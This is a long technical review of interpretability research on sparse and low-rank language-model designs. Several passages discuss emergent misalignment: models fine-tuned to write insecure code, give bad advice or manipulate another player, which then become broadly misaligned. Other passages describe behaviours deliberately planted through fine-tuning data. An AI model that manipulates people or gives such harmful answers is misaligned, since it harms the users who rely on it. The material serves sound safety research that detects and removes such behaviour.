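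This suggests that a rank-1 adapter gives a researcher a smaller object to study without making it more readable. Someone can go through all 448 activations, whereas Ward and colleagues had to sample the neurons. But each activation was no easier to describe than a neuron. Readability improved when they expanded the 448 numbers into more than four times as many units, which is the opposite of reducing dimensions. (Some of the improvement may come from splitting broad features into narrow ones that are easy to name.)

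The ratings also measure only whether a description fits the excerpts used to write it, which is the least demanding standard. Ward and colleagues suspect that such descriptions often miss a feature's true role.

Ward and colleagues tested for causal effects by removing parts of the adapter. Removing all the attention adapters lowered performance, but it stayed above the base model's. Removing all the MLP adapters lowered it much more, to below the base model's on one benchmark. These tests show which parts of the adapter matter, but not what any one direction means. Ward and colleagues also tried steering the model along individual directions, with inconclusive results. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait,". Steering that strong could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the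 direction's usual function.

Low-rank adapters can also support interpretability less directly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an adapter to improve a model's performance when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. Adapting only the layer after the autoencoder achieved much of the benefit of adapting all the layers. The interpretable units come from the autoencoder, and the adjustment takes less compute because it is low-rank.

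### What a single direction means

Simpler behaviours need only one dimension in a single matrix. Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, write insecure code or manipulate another player into saying a particular word. They then asked the models about themselves. The answers reflected the trained behaviour nearly as often with a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer as with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

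They also replaced the adapter with a constant steering vector, which is the same for every input. They obtained one version from the main direction of the changes that the adapter made to the activations, and trained another directly. The table gives the share of answers that reflected the trained behaviour:

| Trained behaviour | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, best layer | Vector taken from the adapter | Vector trained directly |
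|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

For these tasks, fine-tuning mostly pushed the activations in one fixed direction, which is a very simple explanation of its effect. Approximating fine-tuning with a single direction isn't always this accurate. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), vectors extracted from adapters for a task about functions matched the adapters in early layers, but the vectors were more variable and generalised worse.

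Even when one direction is enough, it is easy to mislabel. Bozoukov and colleagues' models all learned to describe their own behaviour, but the directions they learned were specific to their tasks. When the researchers trained the same base model separately on risky choices and on insecure code, the resulting directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and the vector for one task had little effect on the other. Labelling both directions "self-awareness" would therefore have led to wrong predictions.

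A similar problem arises with *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-1 adapter and found that the adapter's direction turned sharply during training, which they associated with the start of the misaligned behaviour. If they were right, a researcher could tell when a model was becoming misaligned by tracking a single vector.

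Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternating between training on risky and safe financial advice. To detect turns, they subtracted the adapter's vector at each training step from its values five steps earlier and five steps later, then took the cosine similarity of the two differences, which is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has doubled back. The similarity spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but this didn't coincide with a change in misaligned answers. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was learning safe or risky advice.

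Masiak and colleagues report that Isayama and colleagues (2026) found the same rotation when they trained on benign data, so the rotation alone isn't a sign of misalignment. Because the adapter has rank 1, researchers can measure the rotation unambiguously, but they still don't know what it means.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is a general direction for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found very similar directions in models trained on different harmful datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, agree that this holds for datasets with a similar format. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In another model, rewriting the medical advice as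 code with the same content gave a direction whose similarity to the original was only 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

Superposition may be part of the explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue that when fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. Because of this interference, a one-dimensional change to the weights can strengthen many features with different meanings.

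### How well a small adapter stands in for full fine-tuning

A small adapter is a convenient way to study fine-tuning only if both change the model in similar ways. Performance is often similar across low ranks. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares adapters of rank 1, 4 and 8 on ten tasks in each of four settings. Average accuracy was 75.5% at rank 1, 77.5% at rank 4 and 75.5% at rank 8, so the extra dimensions did not consistently improve it.

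A rank-1 adapter shows one way to produce a behaviour, but full fine-tuning may produce it differently, even if the two perform similarly. In the image-generating models studied in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, small adapters trained directly did about as well as steering vectors, but a rank-1 piece cut from the reinforcement learning update did worse than the steering vectors. A one-dimensional solution can therefore exist even when ordinary training spreads its update over more dimensions.

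Low-rank and full fine-tuning sometimes even produce different behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 adapter and with full fine-tuning. Only the adapter made the model broadly misaligned. It moved the model's representations towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI found that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks, although higher ranks steadily improved performance on the training task. FAR.AI's results were noisy, but together with the Qwen experiment they suggest that limiting rank can change what a model learns.

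A small update to the weights also need not cause a small change in activations. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, measured the difference between the activations of Gemma 2 9B with and without adapters of rank 4 to 32. The difference was about 18 times larger in layer 38 than in layer 5, and it affected all 3,584 coordinates. (This doesn't show that it used many directions, since a single slanted direction can also affect every coordinate.)

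Prasanth K then tried to describe the difference with sparse autoencoders that others had fitted to the base model. Their reconstruction error was always larger than the difference itself, so guessing zero would have been more accurate. New autoencoders fitted to the difference had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65. The original autoencoders may have failed partly because they were built for whole activations. Even so, researchers can't assume that labels for the base model's features will explain an adapter. The experiment used one training seed.

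### A wider adapter with few active latents

Masiak and colleagues argue that activations of a rank-1 adapter are "polysemantic by construction", because a single direction has to encode everything the fine-tune teaches. Ward and colleagues' figure of 22% fits this, but the argument seems too strong as a general rule. Ward and colleagues' adapter had 448 directions, so none had to encode everything, and some were apparently monosemantic. A narrow fine-tune, such as one that teaches a preference for risk, may also have only one thing to encode. The argument is more convincing when a few directions have to encode a broad skill.

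The alternative, which they call TopKLoRA, is to make the adapter wider but let it use only a few of its dimensions at a time. The change in the layer's output is

(α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

In Gemma 2 2B, each adapter has 64 latents and keeps the eight largest at each token. Each latent has a read direction, which determines when it is active, and a write direction, which it adds to the output. Training uses only the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Masiak and colleagues prefer this approach to fitting a sparse autoencoder afterwards, because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations rather than to affect behaviour.

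The ReLU and the TopK rule also remove most of the ambiguity in the latents. Replacing z₁ and z₂ with their sum and difference now changes the output, because the adapter sets negative and small values to zero before applying B. One can still reorder the latents or multiply them all by the same positive number, but neither mixes their meanings.

To test whether this makes a behaviour easier to locate, Masiak and colleagues trained models with a known behaviour planted in the fine-tuning data. They then searched for a set of latents that passed two tests. Switching off the set had to eliminate the behaviour on every test prompt, and keeping only that set had to preserve it. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary (dense) adapters of equal rank. These are the median sizes of the resulting circuits, as a share of all the adapter's latents:

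| Model and adapted layers | Dense adapter | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% |

TopKLoRA's circuit was smaller than the dense adapter's in all 30 pairs of models trained with the same seed, and it was usually more specific. In the nine-layer Gemma models, switching off the circuit preserved 98% of the improvement in instruction-following with TopKLoRA and 28% with the dense adapter. In one-layer models of both kinds, switching it off usually destroyed most of the improvement, so sparsity wasn't enough to make the circuit specific without several layers.

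The latents of a dense adapter are arbitrary, which complicates the comparison of circuit sizes. A different choice of M could concentrate the planted behaviour in fewer latents without changing the model. Some of the dense adapters' disadvantage may therefore come from the axes the researchers happened to use. This matters less to someone who has to work with the latents as they are, since a good M would be hard to find.

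The method also does not identify a unique mechanism. In a further test, Masiak and colleagues restricted training of the planted behaviour to 504 of the 4,032 latents in the nine-layer Gemma models. A median of 98% of the circuit lay within those latents, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, but other sets of latents could also produce the behaviour. A circuit that passes both tests is therefore a sufficient explanation, but there may be others.

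Even the small circuits contain many latents, with a median of about 300 in the nine-layer Gemma models and about 400 in the all-layer models. Masiak and colleagues treated these latents as unlabelled parts of a circuit and didn't study whether people or language models could describe them individually. Their results support using wider, sparser adapters to find and remove a behaviour, but don't show whether the latents are easier to interpret than the activations of a rank-1 adapter.

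## Language models with few active units per token

TopKLoRA limits the number of active units in a small addition to a model, but researchers have also built this kind of limit into whole language models. Limiting active units has more theoretical support than any other limit on dimensions, as long as the model has enough units overall.

The models in these experiments are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP then processes each token separately by expanding its list into a wider layer of units and compressing the result. Most researchers put the limit in or around the MLP, because its nonlinear function makes features more likely to align with individual units.

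### Soft sparsity can hide features

An early attempt came from the group behind *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP's usual nonlinear function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU preserves most of a feature's strength when the feature has a unit to itself, but removes much of it when the feature is spread over several units. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks small activations without setting them to zero, so the sparsity is soft.

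To test whether this made units easier to interpret, the researchers trained models with 1 to 64 layers, with and without SoLU. They examined 60 units from each model for a minute or two apiece, without knowing which model a unit came from. They counted a unit as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, and with 60 units per model, that difference could easily be due to chance.

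SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step, which rescales the list of activations to a standard size, restored the lost performance. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it did so partly by allowing superposition again.

Multiplying every activation by the same constant doesn't change LayerNorm's output. So when SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), LayerNorm undoes the change before the rest of the network receives the signal. But a researcher who looks at the units before LayerNorm sees only weak activations, which are easy to dismiss. Features spread across several units lose their influence only when a strong single-unit feature is also present. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 1, 0) into about (3.6, 0.04, 0.04, 0), and rescaling can't restore the original proportions.

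To check this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand texts that activated a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. This evidence is informal because he knew which texts were which. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to find than in an ordinary model and may have made others harder to find. They later became more pessimistic about their test as well, because a unit's strongest activations can all fit one rule even when its weaker ones don't.

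### Codes that are either on or off

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) made the limit much stricter. They gave each part of a trained transformer a *codebook*, a large collection of directions called codes, and fine-tuned the model with the codebooks in place. At each token, the network replaces each part's activation vector with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. A code is either on or off, so the network can't encode features in weak activations.

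Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on sequences of two-digit numbers, in which only ten of the 100 possible numbers can follow any given number. Some codes identified a particular number with an average precision of 97.1%. The best single neurons reached 70.5% with thresholds set to catch the same share of cases. Other codes stood for a number together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations, and each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, so the codes separated features that the neurons had to share. Replacing the active codes with those for another number made the model predict what would follow that number.

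However, the analysed model used only one code at a time in each codebook, and 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. Raising the number of active codes per codebook from one to 128 brought this back up to 96%.

The codebooks also raised the loss substantially on ordinary text. With eight active codes in each attention codebook, a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had a loss of 2.74, up from 2.41. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did about as well. The codes did control what the model wrote. Switching on the codes for football raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

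Codes also detected simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher average precision than neurons. This comparison favours the codes, because Tamkin and colleagues chose codes that already looked interpretable and then searched for neurons to match them. A neuron could respond just as clearly to some other pattern and still score lower on this test.

### Limiting the residual stream

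In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with a TopK rule on the residual stream. In all but the last two layers, the rule let only 64 of the stream's 1,024 or 2,048 numbers be nonzero at each token. They introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training because this helped the models learn.

The table compares the 24-layer models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, mostly with four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

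| Residual stream | Perplexity, training-style text | Perplexity, Wikipedia | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers, dense | 11.8 | 16.0 | 56.3% |
| 1,024 numbers, 64 active | 15.0 | 25.9 | 30.5% |
| 2,048 numbers, dense | 9.3 | 11.7 | 64.1% |
| 2,048 numbers, 64 active | 11.6 | 22.0 | 32.6% |

Doubling the width made up for the sparsity on text like the training data, where the wider sparse model did slightly better than the narrower dense one. It did not do so on Wikipedia or on the science questions, where the sparse models scored only a little above chance. Takahashi and colleagues describe the sparse models' accuracies as largely on par with those of the dense models. That is true of some of their other tests, but on a few of those the dense models were also close to chance, because the tests are so hard for models of this size.

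Takahashi and colleagues measured interpretability by calculating how evenly each unit's activation was spread over the vocabulary. The entropy was about 6–7 in the sparse layers and 8–9.5 in most layers of the dense model. If they used natural logarithms, 6.5 is equivalent to an even spread over about 670 tokens and 9.4 to an even spread over about 12,000. The sparse units are clearly more selective, but a unit that is active less often will usually respond to fewer tokens anyway, and those tokens need not have anything in common. To support the stronger claim that the units are interpretable, they give examples, including a unit for "work" that made the model write about work when they amplified it.

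### The Sparse Transformer

The Sparse Transformer leaves the residual stream dense and instead limits how many MLP units are active for each token. Adding units takes little extra compute, since widening an MLP doesn't widen the rest of the network. Korznikov and colleagues set each MLP's width to M × 256 units, with seven values of M from 1 to 64. For each width, they trained one model with each limit of K = 8, 16, 32 and 64 active units and one with no limit, 35 in total. They trained every model on the same 4.9 billion tokens of children's stories in the same order.

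They chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8 for closer study and compared it with dense models in the detection test:

| Model | Units per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 (equal loss) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (equal width) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

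Since guessing scores 0.5, the sparse model's units were about three and a half times as far above chance as those of the dense model with equal loss. Most of this gain comes from sparsity, since going from the dense model of equal loss to the dense model of equal width adds 0.06, and limiting the active units adds another 0.20. The dense scores also rise with width, as expected from the small-network experiments. Their intervals overlap, but none of these results support making the layer narrower.

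The researchers also looked at 20 randomly chosen units by hand and found a recognisable pattern in each. One responds to planning verbs, one to loud noises and one to the moral at the end of a story. Another responds to the punctuation just before a surprise, as in "she saw something strange:". This unit has the same weakness as SoLU's units. At half its maximum strength it still responds to surprises, but at a tenth of the maximum it also responds to "it" in a sentence about throwing away a telephone. The detection test gives little weight to such weak activations because it picks active texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the unit.

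The difference in scores is too large to be explained by which units were sampled, but it comes from a narrow setting. The scores cover 100 units per model, out of about 41,000 in the sparse one. The intervals account for that sampling but not for variation between training runs, because all 35 models used the same random seed. The model also has only five layers and was trained on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot represent features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge. Those features might be harder to describe even in a sparse model.

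The model's circuits are also small. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer units reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the expected word, with a median of 12. The remaining units could often predict the word without them. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three units were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left about 90% of the original probability. Someone who read only those three units would correctly understand one way the model predicts the word but miss the others.

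Korznikov and colleagues didn't extract circuits from their dense models, so it is unclear how much of this compactness comes from the sparse training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when built from MLP neurons as when built from SAE latents. Small circuits may be possible without limiting active units, although the units in them could be harder to describe.

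### What sparsity costs in width

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final losses of all 35 models:

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.032. To cancel this increase, M has to grow by a factor w for which w^0.038 = 8^0.015, so w = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3.

This estimate is rough. It varies from 1.9 to 3 when the two exponents are set to the ends of their confidence intervals. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.44 for the model studied, while the actual loss was 1.466. That error of nearly 2% is more than half the size of the effect being estimated.

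The factor of 2.3 also compares one sparse model with another. The comparison with a dense model is less favorable. The sparse model with 8,192 units per layer had about the same loss as the dense one with 1,024, so someone who wanted to read every unit would have eight times as many to read, though each would be much easier to describe. Very wide layers also waste some units. At M = 64 and K = 8, about 23% of units were almost never active, even though the researchers reset inactive units throughout training. At M = 32, the figure was 3.5%.

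### Compressing the sparse layer

The eightfold difference in width suggests that the dense model may pack a similar set of features into fewer units. To observe this packing, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate the third of the sparse model's five MLPs. The dense layer was fairly accurate, with an error of about 8% of the variation in the original layer's output.

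They then measured each dense unit's average activity when a given sparse unit was active. About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of the response to each sparse unit. In the other direction, about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each dense unit. The two numbers are consistent, since linking each of the 8,192 sparse units to 20 of the 1,024 dense units gives an average of 160 sparse units per dense unit.

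One dense unit combined four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". The weights were also consistent with this mixing. The average weights of the sparse units that corresponded to a dense unit had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with that dense unit's weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

The figure of 150 may overstate the mixing somewhat. Eight sparse units are active at every token, so a dense unit that copied just one of them would also appear to be related to others that tend to be active at the same time. The same problem affects the paper's finding that sparse units often active together shared more dense units. Such units are active on many of the same tokens, so their average effects on the dense layer would look similar whether or not they shared dense units.

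Even so, this is the closest thing to a direct test of packing in a language model. The features came from training on text, the layer had to keep nearly all the information, and making it narrower produced units that each responded to many things. But the dense layer was trained only to imitate. A narrow layer trained on text could also drop some features, as the small networks did, because it would need only those that help predict the next word.

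### A fixed dictionary inside the model

A wide sparse layer takes a lot of memory and compute if the model has to store and search thousands of learned directions at every step. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) reduce both by calculating the directions from a formula. In their ParityTransformer, a bottleneck before every MLP replaces the incoming vector with a combination of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. The main version's dictionary has about 33,000 directions, of which 48 are active per token.

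The first directions in the dictionary are the coordinate axes. In each of the others, all coordinates have the same magnitude, and their signs depend on the direction's index written in binary. Each coordinate uses a particular selection of the binary digits, and it is positive if that selection contains an even number of ones and negative if the number is odd. For example, direction 5 is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and last digits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate that uses the first two digits is negative because only one of them is.

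Two directions like this have a dot product of

1 − 2Δ/d

where d is the number of coordinates and Δ is the number of coordinates where their signs differ. They are perpendicular if they differ in exactly half. Mack and colleagues chose the selections of digits using the theory of error-correcting codes, which also needs strings of bits that differ in many places. They prove that no two directions have a dot product larger than 2/√d + 1/d. With 2,048 coordinates this is about 0.045, which means that any two of the calculated directions differ in between about 978 and 1,070 places.

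To choose the active directions, the bottleneck first keeps the 16 coordinates with the largest absolute values. Each of these has a fixed set of "children" among the calculated directions. The bottleneck compares only these children with the input and keeps the best 32. This avoids searching the whole dictionary, but a calculated direction can be active only when one of its parents is.

Unlike an SAE's dictionary, this one never adapts to the model. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will become interpretable if the model can use only a few at a time, presumably because the rest of the network learns to represent its features along them. This agrees with the theory that limiting the number of active units can align features with units. The choice of directions matters less than having a limit defined in terms of them.

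A direction's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs usually had unrelated meanings. The four-feature example also had pairs of features on opposite sides of one direction, but here it happens in a language model with plenty of directions. Mack and colleagues treat the positive and negative sides as separate features, which is easy once one knows that their meanings can differ.

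### What the ParityTransformer costs and gains

The researchers trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Dense models with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss after 2.1 and 3 billion tokens, so the ParityTransformers needed 9.4 and 6.7 times as much text. Each token also took about 1.5 times as long to process in the smaller model and 1.2 times as long in the larger one. Multiplying these gives a total cost of about 14 and 8 times that of a dense model. (Mack and colleagues put the cost of weight-sparse models, which limit connections instead of active units, at 100 to 1,000 times.)

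The larger model performed only as well as a dense model trained on 3 billion tokens, which is very little text for its size. The resources needed to match a well-trained model could be different.

Mack and colleagues fitted SAEs to the dense model and compared their latents with the ParityTransformer's features on the SAEBench tests. The ParityTransformer did slightly better on *sparse probing*, which measures how well a few features can predict a labelled property of the text. It scored 0.802, compared with 0.786 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.769 for a Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad features before narrow ones. It also showed almost no *feature absorption*, in which a latent for a general property stays inactive on some text with that property because a more specific latent represents it instead. But it did worse on automated interpretability, scoring 0.796, compared with 0.859 for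 the TopK SAE and 0.891 for the Matryoshka SAE.

The researchers also tried to change specific predictions by editing features, for example to make a model write "she" instead of "he" after the name of an occupation. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the SAEs in all three tasks. Part of this advantage may come from how they counted edits. One edit in the ParityTransformer could swap an active feature for a different one, but the same swap in an SAE would take two edits because each edit changed the value of a single latent. This could make a real difference, since they tested only one, two and four edits.

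The ParityTransformer has another advantage, independent of these scores, which is that its MLPs receive only the 48 active features, so any information they use must be visible there. SoLU doesn't guarantee this, and neither does an SAE, because the dense model never uses the SAE's reconstruction. The guarantee doesn't cover attention, which still receives the full residual stream. When Mack and colleagues put the bottleneck before attention instead, the features seemed harder to interpret.

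### Two studies with different baselines

The Sparse Transformer's units scored much higher than its baseline and the ParityTransformer's features scored lower than theirs, which could look like a disagreement about whether built-in sparsity helps. But the two groups compared their models with different things:

| What the test scored | Korznikov and colleagues | Mack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
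| Neurons of a dense model | 0.605 and 0.667 | – |
| Features of a model trained to be sparse | 0.866 | 0.796 |
| SAE latents fitted to a dense model | – | 0.859 and 0.891 |

Both sets of results fit the idea that sparse features built into a model are easier to describe than ordinary neurons but no easier than the latents of a good SAE. Neither study compares all three; Korznikov and colleagues didn't score SAEs fitted to their dense models, and Mack and colleagues didn't score dense neurons. Numbers in different columns aren't comparable, because the models differ in size and training data (children's stories or educational web pages) and the tests used different numbers of texts.

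The comparison with SAEs also depends on what the description is for. An SAE can learn any directions that reconstruct the activations well, and these may be easy to describe without being the ones the model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the Sparse Transformer, whose true units are known. They fitted an SAE to the output of one MLP and gave it the right number of latents and the right active count. Its reconstruction error was only about 4%, but the average cosine similarity between a true unit's output direction and the closest SAE latent was 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match.

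A *transcoder*, which is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, reached 0.709. It did better than the SAE, even though the SAE receives that output as its input. This is probably because a transcoder has to imitate the MLP's computation as well as describe the result.

A high score for SAE latents is therefore weaker evidence of a faithful explanation than the same score for units the model is forced to use. SAEs fitted to untrained, random networks can also score surprisingly well. For someone who wants to label an existing model, fitting an SAE takes far less compute than training a new model with built-in sparsity, and the SAE's latents may be easier to name. But built-in sparsity removes the doubt about whether the model uses the named features.

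### Penalties compared on one small model

Most of these models use a hard limit. An undated essay, *Training for Interpretability*, compares one with several penalties on the same network, a model with about 30 million parameters trained on children's stories. It measures polysemanticity by how evenly a unit's activity is spread over different kinds of context. The author also inspected 20 units from each of four versions by hand. These are the results at the settings the essay reports in most detail:

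| Training | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Units judged monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.8 | – | 5 of 20 |
| TopK, 10% of units active | 20.5 | −30% | 9 of 20 |
| Penalty on activity in mixed contexts | about 20.3 | −20% | 7 of 20 |
| L1 penalty | about 22.8 | −5% | – |
| Penalty on correlated units | about 21.3 | +15% | 4 of 20 |

TopK gave the largest improvement, with only a small downside. The L1 penalty lowered the share of active units from about 85% to 60% but had little other effect. A model can reduce this penalty by making every activation slightly smaller, whereas TopK sets a unit to zero even if it only just misses the cutoff.

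The penalty on correlated units reduced the correlations by about 40%, yet the units became more polysemantic. Yan and colleagues treated low overlap between activations as a sign of monosemanticity, but this experiment suggests that units can become less monosemantic even as their activations overlap less.

These results come from one training run per setting, so a difference of four or five units out of 20 could be chance. The penalty on mixed contexts acts on the quantity that the test measures, so its 20% improvement is weaker evidence than TopK's 30%. TopK's drawbacks were that about 35% of its units were never active on the test stories, and that SAEs fitted to the model reconstructed the activations less accurately, though they needed fewer latents.

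A different approach is to penalise a model for being hard to decompose. *sae regularization produces more interpretable models* trained SAEs alongside a tiny language model of Shakespeare's plays, which had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The SAEs' errors and counts of active latents were added to the model's loss. The researchers then discarded those SAEs and fitted new ones. At about 50 active latents, replacing the model's activations with the new SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions less than it did in normally trained models, though the benefit was unreliable in the third layer.

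This shows that training can make activations easier to rebuild from a few latents. Nobody described or scored the latents. The researchers acknowledge that a model could do better on their measure by combining several features into each latent, but they saw no sign of this in the features they examined.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model, a common design for large language models, divides the MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model is therefore wide overall but has few units active at a time. Companies already use this design to save computation, so any gain in interpretability would require little extra computation.

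There is some evidence that having few active units per token makes language models easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes to compare experts with ordinary MLPs and found that experts were less polysemantic. It then used a language model to label hundreds of whole experts, and concluded that many specialise in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks. Earlier work had suggested that experts specialise in either broad subjects, such as biology, or individual tokens. An expert contains many units, though, so a label for the whole expert is a coarser explanation than a label for each unit.

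The router also limits only which groups of units are available, and many units inside a chosen expert can be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues note that the active units in ordinary mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic. They could still be less polysemantic than the units in dense models.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) therefore limit activity at both levels. Their model, MoE-X, makes activations sparse within each expert and sends tokens to the experts whose activations would be sparsest. They tested it on chess and on ordinary text, where it had lower perplexity than GPT-2. They also report that it was more interpretable than SAE-based approaches, whereas Mack and colleagues found the opposite for the ParityTransformer. Part of the reason may be that MoE-X can learn its own directions, while the ParityTransformer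 has to use directions that a formula fixed in advance.

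## Networks with few connections

Researchers can also limit the connections between a network's units while keeping the same number of units or even adding more. This leaves fewer inputs to check when tracing the source of a unit's value, and the reduction grows with every layer. A trace back through two layers has a million paths if every unit takes input from 1,000 units in the layer below, but only 100 if each takes input from ten, no matter how many units the layers contain.

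Limiting connections can also change what the units represent. In an ordinary (dense) network, spreading a feature over 50 units needs no extra weights, since all the weights are already there. When most weights must be zero, every unit that uses the spread-out feature needs 50 connections instead of one. The limit therefore favors aligning features with individual units, as does allowing only a few units to be active at once.

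Superposition adds a further problem in dense networks. When features overlap, a weight that passes on one feature also passes on a little of the others. These *interference weights* make features look connected even when the connection serves no purpose. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short note by one of the researchers who developed weight-sparse transformers, says the big advantage of setting most weights to zero is that it guarantees there are no interference weights. This guarantee holds only if the units themselves are treated as the features, and a unit with three connections can still be polysemantic.

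### Pruning ordinary networks

The simplest way to remove connections is *pruning*, which deletes the smallest weights of a trained network. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) introduced a popular version that resets the remaining weights to their starting values after each round of deletion and trains them again. The resulting networks can be much smaller than the originals and about as accurate.

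In 2020, Böhm, Kirk and Gavenčiak used this method to see whether a sparse network is easier to read. Their network had two hidden layers of 32 units each and 26,432 weights, and it classified handwritten digits with over 95% accuracy. Pruning left 539 weights (2%) and lowered accuracy to 90.5%. They then drew the pruned network's computation as a graph, with a point for each value or operation and an arrow wherever one feeds into another. The graph had 963 points and 1,173 arrows, and they found it hard to get any insight from it.

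The researchers found a network with about 47 times as many weights easier to interpret, because nearly all its weights were in the first layer, where they could view each unit as an image showing which pixels raise or lower its value. They left that layer unpruned and removed weights only from the two layers after it. Accuracy rose to 93.5%, and the graph for each digit fitted in one readable diagram, although it was less clear what the first-layer images detected. The score for the digit 2 was a constant, so the network answered "2" whenever the other nine scores were low enough.

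The approach worked less well for convolutional networks. These apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so each weight appears in the graph many times. One network had only 187 weights left and an accuracy of 80%, but its graph for the digit 7 still had 1,659 points.

Pruning, or removing connections, seems to do little to make individual units easier to interpret. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports that Frankle and Bau found in 2019 that pruning didn't affect interpretability until accuracy dropped significantly. They measured interpretability by counting the units in image classifiers that responded to recognisable concepts.

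*Concept-Monitor* also reports that some units became interpretable after pruning alone, with the remaining weights reset to their random starting values and not retrained. These units responded to simple concepts such as colours. The pruned networks differed from random ones only in which weights had been deleted, so choosing what to delete can itself be a form of learning. This is a problem for anyone who deletes parts of a network to discover what it was already doing, because the deletion may create the behaviour they find.

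### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections during training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers.

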